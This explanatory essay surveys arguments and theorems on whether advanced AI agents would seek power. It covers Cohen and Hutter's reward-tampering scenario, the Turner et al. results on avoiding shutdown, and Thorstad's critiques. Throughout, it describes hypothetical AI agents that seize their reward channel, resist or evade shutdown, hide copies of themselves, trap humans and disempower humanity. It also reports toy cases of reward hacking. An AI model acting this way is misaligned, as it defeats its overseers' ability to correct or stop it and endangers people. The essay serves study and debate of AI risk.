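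Cohen accepts that the argument would not apply to some AI systems because they break one of its assumptions. Agents that plan only for the short term may find the test not worth running, which breaks the fourth assumption. A program that has only seen chessboards would probably break the third, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one that also includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. If designers locked the AI in a sealed room with its operator until the task was over, they might be able to prove that it couldn't interfere with its reward, which would break the fifth. However, he expects many people to want capable agents that make long-term plans in the real world, and few of them to take precautions against this problem.

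Competition for energy is the last step of the argument. Once the agent controls the camera, its goal is to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. Asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans could prevent this, and the agent can always use more energy to protect against them. If the camera were already 99.9% safe and the energy we use to grow food would make it 99.91% safe, the agent would take the energy, because it has no other use for it. It resembles Bostrom's agent that keeps checking whether it has made exactly 32 paperclips. Cohen and Hutter conclude that we would be competing with it "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

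People would be in danger even if energy were unlimited. The University of Oxford press release *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera records a person smiling. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then kill anyone who could remove it. The agent and people are competing for control of the camera, as Omohundro's chess robot and the engineer compete for control of the switch.

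Most of the argument's assumptions concern what is likely, so it is not a theorem, and someone could accept five of them and reject the sixth. Cohen's essay estimates the chance that people would survive the development of AI capable of taking over the world. Using figures he considers optimistic, he arrives at 61% at most, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Of those 61 percentage points, 48 come from governments or other groups preventing anyone from deploying dangerous systems. Only 10 come from the possibility that every such system built by careless people would happen to break one of the assumptions. These figures are his own judgements, but they show that he did not consider catastrophe certain.

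Critics mostly dispute the idea that a trained agent would want reward. One reader of *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* gave the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but who may still refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent might understand that it could cover the camera, but choose not to because it wants a better world.

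Cohen had already answered a related objection by imagining an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then do that. He argues that once the agent had learned that this works, it would do the same elsewhere. He thinks people don't chase reward like this because many of our desires are innate rather than learned through reinforcement learning.

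The video games show that a very capable agent must be *able* to investigate where its reward comes from, but not that it would care about reward above everything else. A person can learn to get high scores in games without caring about scores in the rest of life. Cohen's point about innate desires explains why humans might be an exception, but it leaves open whether training could give an AI other desires too. If it could, the agent might behave like the monk.

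Cohen and Hutter have since argued that an AI that has learned only to imitate people is much safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) examines six arguments that such an AI could cause human extinction, even if it were very advanced, and rejects all of them. Two of the six come from Yudkowsky. The danger Cohen and Hutter described in 2022 therefore depends on how developers train an AI, not on its intelligence alone.

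### From six assumptions to "finite resources"

Cohen announced the 2022 paper on Twitter that September. IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* quotes his "short version", in which he wrote that the agent could always use more energy, but people need some energy to grow food. He said this puts us in "unavoidable competition with a much more advanced agent".

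Cohen then told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, in an interview that he would be "extremely uncertain" about what would happen if resources were infinite. With finite resources, he said, competition was unavoidable, and we shouldn't expect to win against something that could outsmart us at every turn. Slashdot reproduced much of Motherboard's article under the same headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*.

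None of the six assumptions mentions finite resources. The interview starts at the last step of the argument, so readers learn that an AI would compete with us for energy but not why it would want so much. Cohen said that it would have an insatiable appetite for energy "to keep driving the probability closer and closer", but without the story of the camera, readers couldn't tell which probability he meant. The article explained generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes pictures and another grades them, but the paper was about agents that plan how to get reward.

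The headlines also dropped the paper's conditions. The paper said that a sufficiently advanced agent would *likely* interfere with its reward, with catastrophic consequences, *if* the assumptions held. Motherboard's headline said that AI "will" eliminate humanity, though the article reported that the paper called nearly all of its assumptions "contestable or conceivably avoidable". BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind* added "soon", but Cohen set no date. He wrote in his essay that he did not expect AI merely as capable as humans to threaten our existence, except by helping to create something more advanced, and he put no upper limit on how long that might take. Futurism's *We're Doomed* did explain that the conclusion depended on the assumptions.

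Reporters took up a fight over resources that Cohen had used in his own summary. University of Oxford publicity also said that such an agent would outcompete us for natural resources and leave us no energy for growing food. The main things missing from the headlines were the reason for the fight and the conditions under which it would happen.

According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, DeepMind, the AI company where Hutter worked, complained instead that the paper named it as his employer by mistake. It said he had contributed only as a university professor. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard kept the headline because its policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors.

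### Two agents in a maze

In Cohen's argument, the conflict arises because an agent has a particular, insatiable goal. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, asked more generally whether one agent loses power when another agent with an unrelated goal gains it. They reported their experiments in a series of blog posts for Gladstone AI, a company Edouard Harris co-founded.

They adapted a definition of power from theorems about single agents. An agent's power in a given position is the reward it can expect from there, averaged over many possible goals. In a maze, for example, an agent at a junction usually has more power than an agent in a dead end, because it can reach more places quickly.

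Harris and Suo put two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. They gave each agent many random goals, with no relation between the human's goals and the AI's. For each goal, the human agent first learned the best way to act while the AI moved at random. They then fixed the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it, because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behaviour will seem fixed by comparison.

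The two agents could occupy 961 combinations of positions, and Harris and Suo calculated each agent's power in every one. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' power, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together or in opposite directions, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. They repeated the experiment with agents that cared mostly about the next few steps and agents that planned far ahead. They also compared a maze in which the agents could pass through each other with one in which they could not share a cell.

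| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative every time, so on average the positions that were good for one agent were bad for the other. The AI's position affected the human's power, but the human's position hardly affected the AI's. For example, when the short-sighted agents could share a cell, the human's power in one position was 0.680 while the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 while the AI stood at a junction.

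Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both had less power when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, which made the conflict milder. The far-sighted AI had the most power when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead end. Harris and Suo had not programmed it to value this, and the advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they made the agents more far-sighted.

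Nothing in the maze is scarce in the way that energy or land is, and the agents don't use anything up, so this result supports the popular account less than it seems to. The agents conflict even when they can walk through each other because Harris and Suo defined each goal to reward *combinations* of positions, such as "human in the corner, AI in the corridor". Whenever the AI moves, it changes what the human can get. The two goals are unrelated, but both depend on where the two agents are, as when two people with different tastes have to choose one colour for a shared room. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and the agents could have passed through each other, neither could have affected the other's reward and the correlation would have been exactly zero.

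The experiment is therefore better evidence about rivalry over control than about competition for goods. It also assumes that the human never stops acting as if the AI were moving at random. Real people would presumably learn to avoid a corridor where they kept getting trapped.

The agents conflicted less when their goals were more similar. In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' power was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated. It reached zero once the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, and agents with identical goals had identical power. This suggests that an AI may need to share our goals to some extent just to avoid conflict with us. But the figure of 0.2 depends on the grid and on how Harris and Suo mixed the goals, so it doesn't show how similar a real AI's goals would need to be.

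In a summary of the series, Harris called the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", though he limited this to the settings they had studied. Harris and Suo also warned that their conclusions rested on "anecdotal examples", as they had run hundreds of experiments and described only a few. They said it would be good news if somebody showed the conflict was less robust than they thought.

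Later researchers have used similar grids to study an AI that is trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces test environments with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point whenever they reach their own target, and the assistant's only objective is to help the user. The tests measure how much of their ability to influence events the bystander loses. A bystander who loses out in this way is competing with the user, whom the assistant is helping, rather than with the assistant itself.

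## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Harris and Suo took their measure of power from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves theorems about an agent acting alone. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that intelligent machines would seek power, and some sceptics suspected that they were attributing human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues therefore described an agent with no instincts and asked which choices would be best for most of the goals it could have. They proved that, in many environments, these are the choices that keep more options open.

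Thorstad notes that most other power-seeking theorems build on this one. The main exception is by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model divides the universe into regions.

### States, actions and rewards

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices that unfold over time. It has five ingredients:

- The *states* are the situations the agent can be in. There are finitely many of them, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
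- An *action* moves the agent from one state to another or leaves it where it is. Chance can play a part, but the examples below don't need it.
- A *reward function* gives each state a number. It stands for the agent's goal.
- The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today.
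- A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

An agent is more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If γ is 0.9, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If γ is 0.99, the total is 100.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Imagine a robot that can either shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it stays in the state Off forever. If it stays on, it then chooses between two other states, A and B, and remains in the one it picks. Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. Rewards along the way then make no difference, so its goal comes down to three numbers, the rewards for Off, A and B.

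If those numbers are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, even though the robot has no wish to survive. It shuts down only if Off has the highest reward, and Off is one of three outcomes that could have it.

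If the robot could reach n end states by staying on and one by shutting down, the highest reward could be in any of n + 1 states. Staying on would be best in n/(n + 1) of cases, which is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

The theorems reach the same result in a slightly different way. If shutting down is best for a goal, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives a goal for which staying on is best. The swap never turns two different goals into the same goal, so at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutting down. Swapping the rewards of Off and B instead gives a separate set of goals that favour staying on, which is why the count is four to two.

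### How to measure power

Turner and colleagues express power, an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state, as a formula.

Write V*(s, γ) for the most discounted reward that an agent with a given goal could earn from state s. An agent's power in that state is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent gets this reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent with a reward of r at every step earns a total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r. Power is therefore the reward per step that the agent could earn in future if it always took the best action for its goal, averaged over the goals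 it might have.

Each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. In Off, the robot gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. When it is about to choose between A and B, it can take the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With three end states to choose from, its power would be 3/4, and with n it would be n/(n + 1).

This is also the share of goals that favour staying on. If the best end state still open to the robot has a reward of 0.8, the chance that Off's reward is lower is also 0.8. So the robot's average reward from staying on equals the chance that staying on is best.

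An option that the agent can only partly use adds less power than one it can use fully. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is or move to a second state, from which it must return immediately. If the agent is very far-sighted, its power is 7/12, or about 0.58. This is more than it would have with only one state, but less than if it could stay in either.

The action that leads to the most power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of randomly drawn goals. Similarly, a large railway station may serve more towns than your local bus stop, but if the bus goes to most of the places you might want to visit, the station is usually a detour. So it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power,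 and the theorems need separate proofs for power and for choices.

### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can count how many favour each choice. Averaging over goals doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which goals are included. For example, if every goal rewarded only being off, Off would be the most powerful state.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each goal only with rearrangements of itself. They take a reward function and list every way of assigning the same numbers to the states, as in the table above. They then count how many of these rearrangements favour each of two options. An option counts as at least as good for most goals if, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other option.

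In symbols, f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g means that, for every reward function R,

(number of rearrangements of R for which f > g) ≥ (number of rearrangements of R for which f < g).

The same definition works when someone is unsure of an agent's goal and assigns probabilities to various reward functions. They then rearrange the states in all of those functions at once.

This is weaker than "most" in everyday speech, because a tied vote is enough. It is also very general, since it applies equally whether the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 or a million, 3 and 2. But each rearrangement gets one vote, however likely it is to be a real machine's goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, and critics have concentrated on this point.

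### The theorems of 2021

Turner and colleagues compare an agent's options in two states by recording how much time each policy would lead the agent to spend in every state, with later visits counting for less. F(s) is the set of all the records the agent could produce starting from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). Roughly, this means that for anything the agent could do from s′, it could do something equivalent from s.

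The paper's main example has two rooms, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. Each room contains two states that the agent can move between. It can stop in either state in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of the left-hand room's options, plus at least one more.

**More options mean more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount rate γ,

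POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ).

If an agent can do everything from one state that it could do from another, then for most goals the first state gives it at least as much power.

**Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose that actions a and a′ lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, then for every discount rate γ,

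P(a is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(a′ is optimal),

where P is the probability that the action belongs to an optimal policy. In words, most goals make it at least as good to go where there are more options. In the example, the agent should usually go right.

Both theorems require the two sets of options to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to satisfy. Even the example of the robot that can shut down doesn't satisfy it, because the robot reaches Off in one step but needs two to reach A or B.

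They therefore prove another theorem, which they call their main result, about agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent cares where it ends up, not how long it takes to get there. The theorem is that these agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final outcomes if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome with no way out, so if there are at least two other states in which the agent could remain, most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

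Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches them. Suppose a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though very few resemble the game's scoring system.

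The result is easy to overstate. For example, it implies that a far-sighted robot will tend not to stay in the exact centre of a room forever, but the robot might still pause there. The robot has more reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't come back from that.

Keeping options open can also be harmless. A robot that breaks a vase permanently rules out every future in which the vase is whole. Leaving the vase alone is therefore a way of seeking power in the technical sense, and Turner and colleagues suggest that most goals would favour not breaking it straight away.

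### What the theorems leave out

The robot that stays on has no rival and bears nobody any ill will. Nothing in its world needs to be scarce, since A and B don't run out when the robot visits them. Four of the six goals would still favour staying on even if its designers had unlimited electricity. The theorems therefore don't need any of the premises of a resource-competition account to support the view that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

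The theorems also don't show that the robot would hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

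A proof of the conjecture would have to include other agents and show that they lose what the robot gains. Harris and Suo found such a conflict experimentally in their maze, but they did not prove it.

The theorems also assume that the agent finds an optimal policy, which real agents rarely do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead you to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they suggest measuring power by the policies an agent knows how to find.

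In one example, an environment has five end states, and the agent can reach two of them only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. If each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random has a power of 1/2. An agent that has found the three easy end states has a power of 3/4, and one that knows about all five has a power of 5/6. So an agent can gain power by learning, without changing anything in its environment.

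### Agents that don't find the best policy

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that the agent acts optimally with retargetability. This means, roughly, that changing the agent's settings, usually its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

They return to Pac-Man and suppose the game can end in only three ways: a ghost catches the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. These correspond to Off, A and B in the table above. Suppose also that whenever an agent's settings lead it to the ghost, swapping the ghost's settings with the cherry's would make it survive. The agent is then retargetable from death to survival, and the swapping argument shows that at least as many settings lead to survival as to death.

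The 2021 paper had left open whether having more such swaps would make the tendency stronger. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it does. If n different rearrangements each redirect the agent from outcomes in a set X to outcomes in a set Y, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour Y as favour X. In symbols,

f(Y | θ) ≥ⁿₘₒₛₜ f(X | θ),

where θ stands for the settings and f for the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in the set. In Pac-Man, the player can swap the ghost with the cherry or with the apple, so n is 2 and survival wins by at least two to one.

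Many kinds of agent satisfy the condition:

- An agent that always picks the outcome with the highest reward satisfies it, as in 2021.
- So does a perverse agent that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* reward. It goes to the ghost only when the ghost's reward is the lowest of the three, which again happens in two cases out of six.
- An agent can satisfy it without any rewards at all. Turner and Tadepalli describe one whose only setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and which goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.
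- A stubborn agent that always goes to the ghost does not satisfy it, because no change of settings would save it.

The theorem is therefore much broader than the one about optimal policies, but its breadth also makes it less surprising. The agent with a number from 1 to 6 survives in five cases out of six because its inventor assigned five of the six numbers to survival.

The tendency to survive also depends on whether the settings apply to the agent's actions or to the consequences of those actions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can start by moving up, down, left or right or by jumping. Suppose that every first move except "down" would kill the player. If an agent's rewards are for *moves*, then "down" has the highest reward in only one fifth of the rearrangements, and the agent usually dies. If its rewards are for *outcomes*,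 most rearrangements favour going down, because many more outcomes are possible for a player who is alive.

The same reasoning suggests that an agent that cares about outcomes will usually leave the game's first room. After 1,000 steps, there are far more screens it could be looking at if it has left than if it has stayed. But this assumes that the agent can find its way out. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the room, so no change to its rewards could redirect it to an outcome outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected.

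Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will tend to produce agents that seek power. A training method is useful largely because developers can use it for many different tasks, which is close to what retargetability means. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli argued that agents were not yet dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated plans needed to resist their designers, and that this would change as agents improved.

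The argument has a gap, because retargetability is a property of the training method and the danger would come from the agent that the method produces. Turner and Tadepalli assume that different rewards would give a trained agent different goals, but they call this speculation, and they warn in a footnote that an agent trained with a reward may not end up pursuing it. They also say that their results are no cause for concern if the AI shares our interests. They suggest, for example, that we would want a map-making robot to prevent people from deactivating it if it were working for us.

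### Agents whose goals come from training

Most possible goals may favour avoiding shutdown, but developers train an agent until it behaves well, which rules out a great many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the remaining goals would still favour avoiding shutdown.

These remaining goals make up the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

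Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent finds itself in a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent never visited the states it can now reach during training. Rearranging their rewards therefore makes no difference to how well a goal fits the training.
2. Suppose that the agent's goal favours shutting down. Pick another state that the agent could reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of shutdown.
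3. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other state's reward again and again. If the agent is far-sighted enough, the new goal therefore favours staying on.
4. If there are n states like this, each goal that favours shutting down corresponds to n different goals that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

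Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach a certain state at its next step and then return to it every three steps. After discounting, these visits are together worth about 3.7 times the state's reward. If shutdown has a reward of 5, the state has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the agent shuts down, because shutting down earns 5 and staying on earns about 3.7. If the rewards for shutdown and the state are swapped, shutting down earns 1 and staying on earns more than 18.

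The theorem guarantees that at least 90% of the goals favour staying on if there are nine states like this, but only at least half if there is one. More states qualify as the agent becomes more far-sighted. If it needs ten steps to reach a state and another ten for each return, the visits together are worth about 0.6 of an immediate one when γ is 0.9, so the state doesn't qualify. When γ is 0.95, they are worth about 1.6, so it does.

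The theorem is closer to the practical question than the earlier ones, but Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions. Two of them concern rewards and training:

- *No reward is negative.* An agent for which every state was unpleasant might prefer to shut down, since it would then have to suffer only once.
- *The new situation has nothing in common with training.* The agent can't get back to any state it visited before. If it could, some rearrangements would change how well the goal fitted its training.

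Krakovna and Kramar's model also gives less reward for shutdown than the 2021 model did. In the 2021 model, an agent that is off collects the reward for being off at every step, whereas in theirs it collects that reward only once. This change makes their proof work for states that the agent can visit only occasionally, but it also means an agent must value shutdown much more highly to choose it.

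The most important assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals consistent with it. Without it, 90% of those goals could favour avoiding shutdown even though training nearly always produced one of the other 10%. Thorstad (2026) argues directly against this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

### Later results

More recent theorems about shutdown often don't rely on counting goals. As Thorstad explains, Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and reasoning, the agent will try to control its shutdown button whenever it cares about the result. It will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will press it itself if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. One of the assumptions is that the agent has no objection to the act of interfering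 with the button.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a similar but simpler result. An optimal agent that gets no reward after shutdown will refuse to shut down whenever it expects a positive total reward from continuing. These results apply to an agent with a particular goal, so they don't depend on how goals are counted. But they don't show how many agents would have such a goal, which is what Turner and colleagues wanted to know.

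Philosophers have used decision theory to study that question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave it more options later. Tarsney defines power using decision trees, without assuming that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent might seek power even if it didn't need power for anything else. They study a theoretical ideal of a general learning agent and connect its tendency to explore with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. They conclude that the agent would seek states with many options partly out of curiosity. Turner and colleagues had considered using empowerment to measure power but rejected it, because it sometimes gives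 two states the same score when one plainly offers more control over the future.

Other researchers have begun to model which tendencies training produces, instead of assuming that every goal is equally likely. In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a very simple program whose reward depended on the hidden quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common during training when it tended to occur in high-quality actions, and rarer when it tended to occur in low-quality ones. Training couldn't produce the trait if no action had it at the start.

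*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training will produce an agent that thinks about how to get reward. In the model, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. On this approach, whether a trained agent avoids shutdown would depend on what it was like before training and which tendencies helped it earn reward, and much less on how many possible goals favour staying on.

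## What the theorems leave unproved

Turner and colleagues did not prove that an AI would try to take power from people, or that training would give it one of the goals they counted. Critics think these gaps leave the case for catastrophe without much support.

### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest form of instrumental convergence, that most agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. The theorems suggest that an AI already trying to take over would resist being switched off, but they don't show that it would try to take over in the first place.

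The theorems also cover agents with harmless goals. A warehouse robot that locks its owners out of the control room has taken some power from them, whatever it does with the extra time, but this is far less than disempowering humanity. Thorstad says the theorems would support a prediction of catastrophe if AI systems saw disempowering everyone as necessary to stay switched on. An AI might instead hide a copy of itself or persuade people that it was too useful to lose. Its choice would depend on how hard people tried to switch it off and how much effort and resources each method took, which the theorems don't cover.

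Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which would partly fill the gap. One argument for this is that an AI that keeps its options open will want as many resources as possible, both to have more options and to stop people from removing any. Thorstad replies that an agent can value options without valuing them above everything else. For example, many students choose a broad degree to keep their options open, but few would cheat a classmate out of a place to get one.

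Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy every rival, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in rival states. They are right that wanting power is compatible with restraint, but states are a doubtful guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Wars are expensive and other countries fight back, so it is hard to tell how much of a state's restraint comes from concern for foreigners and how much from fear of losing.

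The word "power" also causes confusion, because in the theorems it means only an ability to achieve goals. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Whether people would lose anything depends on what the agent wants and what it would count as success, both of which the theorems leave open by design.

### The Dreamland problem

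Suppose an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave, which is why most goals favour one of the rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never get out. In every state there, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

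If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem used to show that most goals favour the rooms over shutdown then shows that most goals favour Dreamland over the rooms. For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and has two possible end states outside Dreamland and 98 inside. If each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest reward, 98% of goals favour going to Dreamland.

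Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remedy, since developers could give every AI a Dreamland and tell it how to get there. Or they could say that a clever agent would see through the trick, because counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another. He has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the method of counting that produced the result about shutdown.

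A small example shows why. The robot from the earlier theorems can choose between Off, A and B, where A and B differ only in the colour of a lamp. If it gives 10 points to Off and 5 to each of the others, it will shut down. The two other arrangements of these numbers favour staying on, but each gives 10 points to one lamp colour and 5 to the other. Among goals that ignore the lamp, one favours Off (10, 5, 5) for every one that favours staying on (5, 10, 10), so the majority for staying on came entirely from goals that depend on the lamp's colour.

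A defender could reply that an agent that stayed in the real world could build its own sheep-counting machine and retire into it later, so its options would include a copy of those in any Dreamland and many more. This deals with the easy remedy, but it doesn't settle which differences between outcomes should count, and the proportion of goals that favour staying on depends on that.

Many goals that people might actually give an AI would fairly clearly give it a reason to stay on. A machine built to cure diseases has a goal that ranks a cured patient above a sick one, and it can't cure anyone while it is off. But we know this from the content of the goal, as we did with Omohundro's chess robot, and counting how many goals favor staying on adds little.

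### Which goals training produces

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent by counting rearranged goals. He imagines an agent in the two-room environment, where each room has an entrance and two further states. He gives each of the environment's eight states a value.

| | Off | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
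| Off swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| Off swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. For a far-sighted agent, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%. Yet the agent in the top row will shut down every time, because it acts on the values it has. The other arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

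Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a man who enjoys robbing old ladies, but that doesn't mean Thorstad had an even chance of becoming that man. If blackmail and murder are added at −150 and −500, helping her is best in only a quarter of the rearrangements of the values, but he is no more likely to hurt her.

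The example shows that counting isn't enough, but not that an AI would turn out well. People inherit a capacity for sympathy and grow up among others who correct them, and training an AI may or may not resemble that. Thorstad says that a superintelligence would need only an imperfect capacity for moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Bostrom could agree that it would see this and still deny that it would care, just as a con artist often understands very well what his victims value without caring about it.

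Similar disputes arise about counting arguments in general. Suppose a program has to sort 20 emails into spam and not spam, and has learned the right answers for 10. There are 1,024 ways to label the other 10, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the program would almost never get all 10 right. Real spam filters do much better because training favours some patterns over others. In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used a similar comparison to argue that counting arguments are no evidence of doom.

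Carlsmith has defended a looser counting argument. If training could produce a dangerous goal in many ways, and nobody has a good explanation of why it wouldn't, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. This argument doesn't require every goal to be equally likely, so the comparison with spam filters doesn't refute it. But it can't support a figure like the 90% in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, and it becomes less persuasive as researchers learn which goals training favours.

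Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorems, has also had second thoughts. He now considers the study of optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and prefers his later paper with Tadepalli because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents.

However, the later theorems still count settings and weight each one equally. They answer the objection that real agents aren't perfect, but Thorstad's old lady example is as much of a problem for them as for the original theorems.

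### How badly a goal would have to go wrong

People who expect catastrophe can argue for it without theorems. They often say that developers will deploy misaligned AI and that it will seek power. Thorstad replies that a little misalignment isn't enough, and describes two kinds that might be. An AI might care far less about some ways of disempowering people than it should. Or it might care, but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. For example, an AI that assigned a value of −1,000 to the disempowerment of humanity and 1 to each paperclip would find the exchange worthwhile for 1,001 paperclips.

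Training has produced bad goals. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours to test drugs on them.

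Thorstad put Russell's idea of giving people tumours in order to cure cancer to GPT-4o, which was far from the best language model available. It refused, replying that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that modern systems understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes, and that the striking failures mostly come from very simple agents.

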